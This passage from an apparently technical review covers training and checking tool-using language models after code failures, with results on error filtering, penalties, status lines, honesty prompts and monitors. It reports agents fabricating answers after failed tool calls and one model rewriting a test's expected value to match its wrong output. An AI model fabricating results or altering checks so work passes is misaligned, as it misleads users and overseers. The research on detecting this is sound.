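- If $s$ is at least 0.5, the system keeps the original reasoning and swaps in the working code and its output.
- If $s$ is below 0.5, it also replaces the original reasoning with what the model wrote before the working code.

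The assumption, which doesn't always hold, is that a small edit fixes a slip, while a large one means the plan has changed. In the constructed example, the failed block, `print(len(values))`, has 18 characters, all of which appear in the 113-character repaired block. The score is $36/131 \approx 0.27$, so the system would discard the original reasoning, although the model only added a definition. Xu and colleagues report that the results depend little on the exact threshold.

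They compared this method with training that was identical except that it kept the errors.

| Starting model | Training record | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Errors kept | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Errors replaced | 72.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Errors kept | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Errors replaced | 44.6% | 31.0% |

Two further results make the 4B gain look smaller. First, the system also replaced failures during the test, and without those replacements the 4B model scored 72.1% on the 2024 problems and 64.6% on the 2025 problems. Second, the model trained with errors did better on the 2025 problems when trained at a lower learning rate, scoring 66.9% on the 2024 problems and 63.3% on the 2025 problems. Compared with that version, the new model without replacements gains 5.2 points on the 2024 problems and 1.3 on the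 2025 problems. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be noise.

Failed calls also became rarer. The version that kept errors averaged 0.6 failed calls per attempt by step 200. When Xu and colleagues switched on replacement at that point, the average fell quickly, and accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the 2024 problems and 1.0 on the 2025 problems. Part of the fall in failed calls may be automatic, because replacement removes them from the record.

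To preserve the 7B model's ability to debug, they replaced errors in 70% of attempts and left the other 30% unchanged. They didn't measure whether the trained model could still repair code after a failed run. Without a comparison of different mixtures, we can't tell whether leaving some attempts unchanged was necessary or whether 30% was enough.

### Choosing the cleaner correct attempts

A simpler approach trains on the unedited attempts that have fewer errors. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *rStar2-Agent* that ordinary GRPO stopped reducing errors after a while. Even in attempts with correct answers, about 10% of tool calls by Qwen3-14B and 15% by Qwen2.5-32B failed.

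Their method generates 32 attempts per problem and trains on 16. It keeps half of the wrong attempts, chosen at random, so that the model still sees many kinds of failure. It also keeps half of the correct attempts, but favours those with a low penalty $p = p_{\text{err}} + p_{\text{format}}$. The first part is

$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the attempt makes no tool calls} \\ \dfrac{\text{failed calls}}{\text{all calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

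The second part is 1 if the answer tag is missing. If there are several answer tags, it is the number of extra tags divided by the number of turns, capped at 1. The chance of selection is inversely proportional to $p$.

This rule usually favours repair over abandonment, although Shang and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. Suppose a model's first block runs, its second fails, and it then finishes correctly without running more code. Half of its calls failed, so $p_{\text{err}}$ is 0.5. If it instead repairs the second block on the first try, one call in three failed, and $p_{\text{err}}$ is 0.33. But if the repair takes three tries, three calls in five failed, and $p_{\text{err}}$ is 0.6. The rule therefore rewards quick repairs and discourages long ones, even when a long repair is the only way to get a supported answer.

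Shang and colleagues compared this with GRPO on the same starting model over 300 steps. With selection, accuracy was higher on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME throughout training, responses were shorter, and the share of failed calls in correct attempts kept falling instead of levelling off. They present these results as curves, without exact figures. The comparison favours their method in one respect, since it generated 32 attempts per problem and plain GRPO only 16. The extra attempts matter because generating attempts usually takes more than 80% of training time, according to Xu and colleagues.

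The finished model, rStar2-Agent-14B, scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME and 69.8% on the 2025 AIME. Those scores reflect the whole training recipe, and the larger models it beat or matched, such as DeepSeek-R1, were built on different base models.

The researchers tried an extra filter that selected fewer correct attempts containing repeated text, but it hurt both accuracy and response length. The filter flagged useful behaviour, such as running similar code on different inputs to check a result. It would probably also flag many repairs, since a repaired program often copies most of the failed one.

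### Discarding attempts that stall

SimpleTIR removes attempts for a different reason. Xue and colleagues noticed that training over many turns often became unstable. Interpreter output differs from the text a model learned from, and the model sometimes responded to it with increasingly improbable text until its responses stopped making sense.

Their filter detects "void turns", which contain neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Examples include half a program, repetitive text and a response that ends too early. An attempt with even one void turn has no effect on the update. They tested several alternatives on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the best score each reached within 1,000 updates.

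| Treatment during training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore tokens whose probability had risen most since sampling | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but still train on the attempt | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Discard every attempt with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

This is the largest effect of any filter discussed here, but it isn't evidence for removing errors. A complete program that crashes doesn't count as a void turn, so failed code and its repairs both stay in training. The ablation measures accuracy and training stability, not how often code failed.

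The filter removes only some abandoned computations. If a model responds to a traceback with a page of algebra and no answer, the turn is void and the filter drops the attempt, but it keeps the attempt if the same algebra ends with a boxed answer.

Xue and colleagues also guard against invented output by pausing the model after each code block until the interpreter responds. Li, Zou and Liu exclude interpreter output from the text the model learns to predict, so that it doesn't memorise particular results. Excluding the output may matter less, since Hwang and colleagues included it in fine-tuning and found no significant difference in performance.

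### Penalties for failed code

The most direct way to discourage errors is to subtract something from the reward when code fails. Li, Zou and Liu tested a penalty of 0.5 for any response that contained code that wouldn't run. A correct answer otherwise earned 1 and a wrong one −1. For attempts with a correct answer, the rewards were therefore:

| What the model did | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
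|---|---|---|
| Wrote no code | 1 | 1 |
| Wrote code that ran | 1 | 1 |
| Wrote code that failed, then repaired it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrote code that failed, then answered by hand | 1 | 0.5 |

With the penalty, a model that repairs its code gets no more reward than one that abandons the computation, and a model that avoids code gets more than either. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty didn't improve accuracy. Li, Zou and Liu suspect that it encouraged overly simple code, which fails less often but solves fewer problems, though the accuracy curves can't confirm this.

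Their default setting also allowed only one code run per response. If the penalty test used that setting, the model could not repair failed code, and the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of penalties in a system that allows retries. Raising the limit to two runs increased average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds.

A penalty can instead target the turn that failed. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Python to examine images and solve visual mathematics problems. Each failed turn receives −0.5, and each turn also receives 0.2 times the total of the turn after it. A turn just before a failure therefore loses 0.1, while a successful repair loses nothing. Unlike the penalty in ToRL, this one treats a mistake differently from its correction.

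To keep the model from avoiding code, CodeDance adds a second reward that depends on how hard the question is:

$$R = w \cdot d \cdot \frac{\text{successful calls}}{\text{all calls}}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(0.5 - \mu)}} - 0.2$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of attempts at the question that were correct, and $w$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one. If only 10% of attempts succeed, $d$ is about 0.63, and a correct attempt whose code always ran earns that much extra. If 90% succeed, $d$ is about −0.03, so using code slightly lowers the reward. One trivial call that runs earns as much as a long program that runs, so this reward encourages the model to use code but doesn't ensure that the code contributes to the answer.

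Song and colleagues compared reward designs on the same base model. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 66.8% with rewards for only the answer and its format, 67.5% with the difficulty-dependent reward, and 68.1% when the penalty for failed turns was added. Removing the penalty severely reduced the share of code that ran, but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The trained model averaged about one turn per question on visual tasks and about two on mathematics, so it rarely had a chance to repair its code.

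Rewarding successful code can lead a model to make tool calls it doesn't need. Song and colleagues also tried a reward for every successful tool call in a correct attempt. The average number of turns rose from 1.42 to 2.26, while accuracy fell from 66.8% to 65.6%. *Tool-R1* (2025) uses a related design, with extra rewards for the proportion of code blocks that parse and the proportion that run without errors. A model could raise both proportions by splitting easy work into many small blocks.

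Xu and colleagues tried a narrower penalty during their work on CLEANER. They paired each failed call with its correction and trained the model to prefer the correction, leaving the surrounding reasoning out of the comparison. The model became slightly better at repairing particular snippets, but it solved no more problems overall, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers suspect that many failures begin in the reasoning, so penalizing only the code does not address the cause and may discourage complex programs.

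A falling error rate is also an unreliable sign of progress. Bai and colleagues saw accuracy rise during training while the share of code that ran successfully fell, but Li, Zou and Liu saw both rise. A model that attempts harder computations as it improves will probably write more code that fails, and a penalty for failed code would push it towards easier ones. Anyone who adds such a penalty should therefore track how much code the model writes and whether its answers depend on that code, as well as how often the code crashes.

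### Learning to recover from error-free demonstrations

ThinC-4B learned to recover from errors without seeing any repairs in its demonstrations. To create them, Hwang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, solve competition problems in code, and kept an attempt only if it met four conditions:

- The final answer was correct.
- Every code block ran without an error.
- The attempt had at least three code blocks.
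- The opening plan took up less than half of the text.

This left 12,200 demonstrations. After fine-tuning on them, the model had a Recovery@1 of 42.9% and recovered in 19.1% of attempts whose first five blocks failed.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, without penalizing failed code. The model made eight attempts per problem, each initially limited to 20 tool calls. After 280 steps, the researchers removed problems it always solved, and after 400 they raised the limit to 40 calls and allowed longer responses. The model's recovery rates after one, two and three initial failures each rose by more than 20 points.

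This rise may simply reflect that the model became better at solving problems in general, including those where its first block crashed, rather than at repairing code in particular. After fine-tuning, its average accuracy on all problems was 48.1%, only about 5 points above its Recovery@1. Reinforcement learning then raised average accuracy by 30 points, more than it raised recovery. But the trained model's remaining failures may fall on harder problems, in which case the figures understate how much its repair improved.

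ThinC's code-only format probably also helped, because the model can't respond to a traceback by working through the algebra in prose. ASTER-4B has the same base model and also learned from error-free demonstrations, but it mixes prose with code and recovered from errors less often.

rStar2-Agent-14B looks like a warning against removing errors during reinforcement learning. Its training favoured clean attempts, and it never recovered after five failed blocks. That is what one would expect from a model with little practice at long repairs. But it has a different base model, size and set of demonstrations from ThinC-4B, so the selection rule may not be the cause.

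To decide whether to keep repairs in the training data or remove them, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with repairs and one without, and give both the same failed programs to fix. CLEANER trained two such copies but measured only accuracy and error counts. Fission-GRPO measured recovery from errors but didn't test removing them from the training data.

Until then, it is reasonable to teach the format with error-free demonstrations and leave failures in during reinforcement learning, on problems that are hard to solve without code. The training harness must also allow several runs per attempt, because a model limited to one run can't practise repairing its code, whatever the reward.

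## Checking the answer before it reaches the user

Even with good training and several retries, a model will fail to repair some computations. In the constructed AIME example, it may answer 74 without mentioning the NameError, and then only a check on the finished answer can catch the problem. Such checks require anywhere from one extra line of output to a second solution of the whole problem.

### A required status line

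The check that takes the least work is an instruction that Sethi and colleagues added to the end of the system prompt. It required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, and the instruction listed examples such as an error, an empty result or unreadable text.

Dishonest responses fell from 97 of the 688 items (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). The line improved 92 responses and made one worse. Adding it to the built-in prompts of three agent frameworks also helped, though less. The rate fell from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. For CrewAI, it fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the domains reserved for the final test.

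Telling the model to verify the tool's result worked less well. Dishonesty was 4.51% when this instruction replaced the one to rely on the tool, and 6.54% when the prompt contained both. Sethi and colleagues think the status line worked better because it gave the model a permitted alternative to answering. That seems plausible, although the fixed format and the list of unusable results may also have helped.

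A program can read the line with a simple text search. When the model wrote FAILED, the judge labelled the rest of the response honest more than 99.6% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated an answer in 46% to 49% of cases, so a harness should treat a missing line as a warning. The text below the line can still be false, since in a few responses the model correctly wrote FAILED and then gave a false reason.

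Every tool result in this experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Anyone who adopts the line should also measure how often the model writes FAILED after a tool has worked. The line may help little after a traceback, because the model already reported every visible error honestly under the deployment prompt.

For failed code, two values are too few, because a model can still reach a correct answer by hand. An equivalent instruction could offer three:

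```
Before your answer, write exactly one of these lines:
answer_source: CODE
answer_source: HAND
answer_source: NONE
Write CODE only if a successful run printed the answer or the values it comes from.
Write HAND if you worked out the answer yourself, even if other code ran.
Write NONE if you have no answer you can support, and leave the answer blank.
```

This wording is untested, but it would give the model a place to disclose a failure when the application accepts only an integer. The harness could also compare the line with its own log. An answer of 74 marked CODE would be suspicious, because the run meant to count the values crashed. If the model marked it HAND instead, it would be reporting its method honestly, but the answer would still be wrong.

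### An honesty prompt and a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues tested a short honesty prompt, which told the agent to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that it hadn't obtained from a tool. They also built a much more expensive monitor. In the monitor, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step once an error has appeared and can send the agent up to five corrections per run. The monitor then checks the final answer in up to four stages:

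1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result and checks again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ. This happens before any grounding objection, because a correct total may not appear in any output.
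4. **Drift.** In the remaining cases, the second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more.

| Outcome | No safeguard | Honesty prompt | Monitor without drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
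| Honest failure | 37.1% | 41.4% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The 41.4% is calculated from the other two outcomes. Among runs without a correct answer, agents fabricated an answer in 32% with no safeguard and in 25% with either the honesty prompt or the full monitor. The short prompt therefore reduced fabrication after a failure about as much as the full monitor did. The monitor's main advantage was that agents recovered more often.

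We can't tell how much of that recovery came from the final check, because the researchers didn't test it without the corrections during the run. A stronger model than any of the agents supplied those corrections. The two Llama models gained about 20 points in correct answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 5.7 points, though its fabrication rate also fell by 6.9 points. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, at most one of them for the final check, on top of the agent's 11 steps.

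In an early version, the second model only judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. Checking values in code is more reliable, but the recomputing stage still rejected some correct answers when a task required a further step, such as converting a total into another unit.

Neither safeguard did much about truncated data. The monitor starts only after an error, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Even when it does act, a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received, so comparing the two would not reveal that data is missing.

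A poorly designed grounding check can do more harm than good. Gurram tested one that withheld an answer if any number in it was missing from the tool outputs. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o mini's answers. Only 24% of these were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall, partly because the check also picked up list numbers and parts of dates. Kaynar and colleagues' version is safer because it flags an answer only if all the main values are missing, and then lets the agent revise it.

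Gurram's full monitor, which also withheld answers after a second tool error, took only about 7 microseconds per attempt. It reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, but withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it to 37.1%. By a stricter measure of correctness, the monitor did worse than chance, as 100 of the 186 answers it withheld were wrong, compared with an expected 130 if they had been chosen at random. Tests of any check that withholds answers should include a comparison with random withholding, since that also reduces the number of wrong answers.

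### Applying the checks to 74 and 70

In the constructed AIME trajectory, the interpreter returned `[5, 7, 9, 11, 13]` and then a NameError. Neither output contains 74, so a grounding check would correctly reject that answer. It would also reject the correct answer, 70, from a model that had remembered the squares of primes and counted by hand.

The recomputing stage wouldn't help, because only the five values in the shortened list were retrieved. Counting them gives 5, which matches neither answer. A model that treated the shortened list as complete and answered 5 would pass both checks.

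The honesty prompt has a similar problem. A model that took it literally might withhold the correct answer, 70, because no tool had returned it. The rule is better suited to reporting a bank balance than to solving a mathematics problem, which a model can sometimes do without a tool.

For mathematics, the objection could instead read, "No run printed this value. Compute it in code, or say that you worked it out by hand." A model that had answered 74 might then add the missing definition, rerun the block and get 70. A model that had already found 70 by hand could keep that answer and disclose that it came from hand calculation.

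### What a successful run proves

Suppose the model does repair the block but starts the inner loop at `a` instead of `a + 1`. The program then allows $a$ and $b$ to be equal and prints 74 without an error. The answer passes the grounding check, and the model can truthfully mark it CODE.

In the data from Bai and colleagues, every code block ran in 36.0% of the wrong responses. They blame programs that ran but contained faulty logic, and suggest that their output can mislead the model into stopping early. Faulty logic probably explains many of these responses, but not necessarily all, because the audit in *When to Trust Tools?* found that models sometimes get the right value from Python and then ignore it.

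Access to Python also changes the kinds of mistakes models make. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), a GPT-5 judge compared solutions written with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter reduced errors in arithmetic and algebra, but logic errors increased in nearly all cases, as did unjustified assumptions, which don't raise exceptions in Python. Fewer solutions were free of errors.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gives an example from business planning, where a program must choose which sites to open and which customers each one serves. The correct minimum cost is 590. A program that omits the cost of opening a site finds 315, and one that omits capacity limits finds 565. In all three cases the solver reports OPTIMAL, which means only that it found the best solution to the problem in the code.

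Code can catch some of these omissions, for instance by checking that the program contains a term for every cost and limit in the problem. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that tests each tool result against conditions it should satisfy. These tests stopped 11.8% of steps, including some that had run normally but were logically flawed. In the AIME example, the harness could require the program to print one pair $(a, b)$ for each value, then check that $a$ and $b$ differ. However, the model that forgot this condition probably won't think to check it, so someone else would have to supply it.

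Having another model read the code may not catch its errors. In *MintEval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, judged 363 programs that models had written from descriptions of trading strategies. It passed all of them, including 175 that ran but didn't trade as described. It did reject all seven programs that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong description, which suggests that it could recognise the wrong strategy but not a faulty version of the right one.

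### Noticing a wrong result

A model may also notice that a result looks wrong. In an early test of this, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong result from a broken calculator. The wrong results were made by changing a digit, the sign or the size of the correct one. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it, even for problems they could solve without the calculator.

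A warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject a result, and half of the results were correct. In that test, the warning led the smaller models to reject many correct results. Errors were harder to notice when the wrong number looked similar to the right one, and when the correct answer was above a million.

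These models are now old, but later studies have found the same weakness in newer ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* identifies silent failures as the hardest for agents to handle. *RITE* (2026) tests prompting shopping agents to question every tool result before using it. All three models detected more errors and fetched the data again more often, but their final success rate rose by less.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results of successful data queries, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, this lowered GPT's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. In one framework, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on numerical tasks fell from 100% to 32%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 100% to 68%. The altered revenue was plausible, so agents could find the error only by checking the original table.

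A general warning about faulty tools may be the wrong remedy for Python, because the interpreter's arithmetic is almost always right and the mistake is usually in the program. A model that learns to distrust the interpreter might ignore correct results even more often. It would be better for the model to check whether its program answers the question and accounts for every condition in the problem.

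### Computing the answer again

The most expensive check is to solve the problem a second time and compare the answers. For the AIME problem, a second program could test each $n$ for two unequal factors of $n+1$:

```python
print(sum(any((n + 1) % d == 0 and d * d != n + 1 for d in range(2, n + 1))
          for n in range(1, 101)))
```

This prints 70, which would reveal an error in a first program that had printed 74. But if the model had overlooked the word "distinct" in the problem, it would probably leave out `d * d != n + 1` here too, and both programs would print 74.

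Checks often share a mistake with the work they are meant to verify. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines why agents' own tests missed errors in engineering simulations. In 71 of the failed submissions (28.5%), the program and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. In one case, Kimi K3 had the correct expected value in its test but replaced it with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output, so the test passed.

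Repeating the whole task doesn't guarantee independence either. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models several times on 50 software repair tasks. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests. In 68% of its failing runs, it consistently misread the task and produced plausible fixes that never passed. If two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

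The second computation is probably best done without access to the first answer or program, and by a different model if possible. Tao and Yin compared a fresh second attempt with one that received the first answer and instructions to check it. When they had altered only the first tool result, even an ordinary second attempt helped, because it could reach the correct data. When later results could also be wrong, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. A faulty program is more like the second case, because running it again gives the same wrong value.

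Computing every answer twice roughly doubles the cost, so a developer might do it only for doubtful ones. One possible signal is the model's confidence in its code. *When to Trust Tools?* calculates this as

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the code block and $p_i$ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position $i$. Code that followed flawed or incomplete reasoning tended to have a lower $C$. The score's value for choosing which answers to recompute is untested, and it may miss misreadings that the model makes consistently, because the model could be confident in those.

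### Repairing, disclosing or reporting failure

*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) describes a system that makes part of this decision with a fixed rule. Each run has a trust score that starts at 1 and falls with every failed step and every empty or very thin output. If the score drops below a threshold, the model gets one chance to revise its plan, and the system runs the new plan. If the score is still low, the model answers with caveats. This keeps the amount of computation predictable, but the score wouldn't fall for a program that runs without errors and prints 74. Enabe compared the whole system with a standard agent but didn't test the scoring rule separately.

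A fuller rule also needs to allow for reporting failure. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a failure report 0, and let a wrong answer cost $L$. If the model's accuracy by hand is $h$, its answer is worth

$$h - (1-h)L$$

on average. This is better than reporting failure when

$$h > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer when it is right more than half the time. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the model has to be right more than 80% of the time.

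Disclosure lowers $L$, because a user who knows that the program failed can check the answer before relying on it. Suppose that the model is right 60% of the time by hand, and that $L$ is 4 without disclosure and 1 with it. The expected value of answering is then $0.6 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1$ if the model hides the failure and $0.6 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2$ if it discloses it. In this example, answering is better than a failure report only if the model discloses the failure.

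Together with the earlier comparison of retries and hand calculation, this gives an order of decisions:

1. **Repair** the code while the retry budget lasts and the next attempt is likely enough to succeed to justify its cost. If a run succeeds, check that its output answers the question, and compute the answer again if a mistake would be expensive.
2. **Answer with a disclosure** if the repairs have failed, the problem contains all the necessary information, and the model's accuracy by hand is above the threshold.
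3. **Report failure** if the missing value exists only in a file or service that the model can't reach, or if the calculation is too long to do reliably by hand.

The developer has to estimate $h$ from problems on which the code failed, since these are probably harder than average. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this estimate, because it can be high for an answer such as 74.

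The model should repair the NameError in the AIME example. If no retries were left, a model that is accurate enough by hand could still answer 74, provided it added, "My program failed, so I worked this out by hand and haven't checked it." If the problem instead required searching millions of cases and every run timed out, the model should report that it has no verified result.
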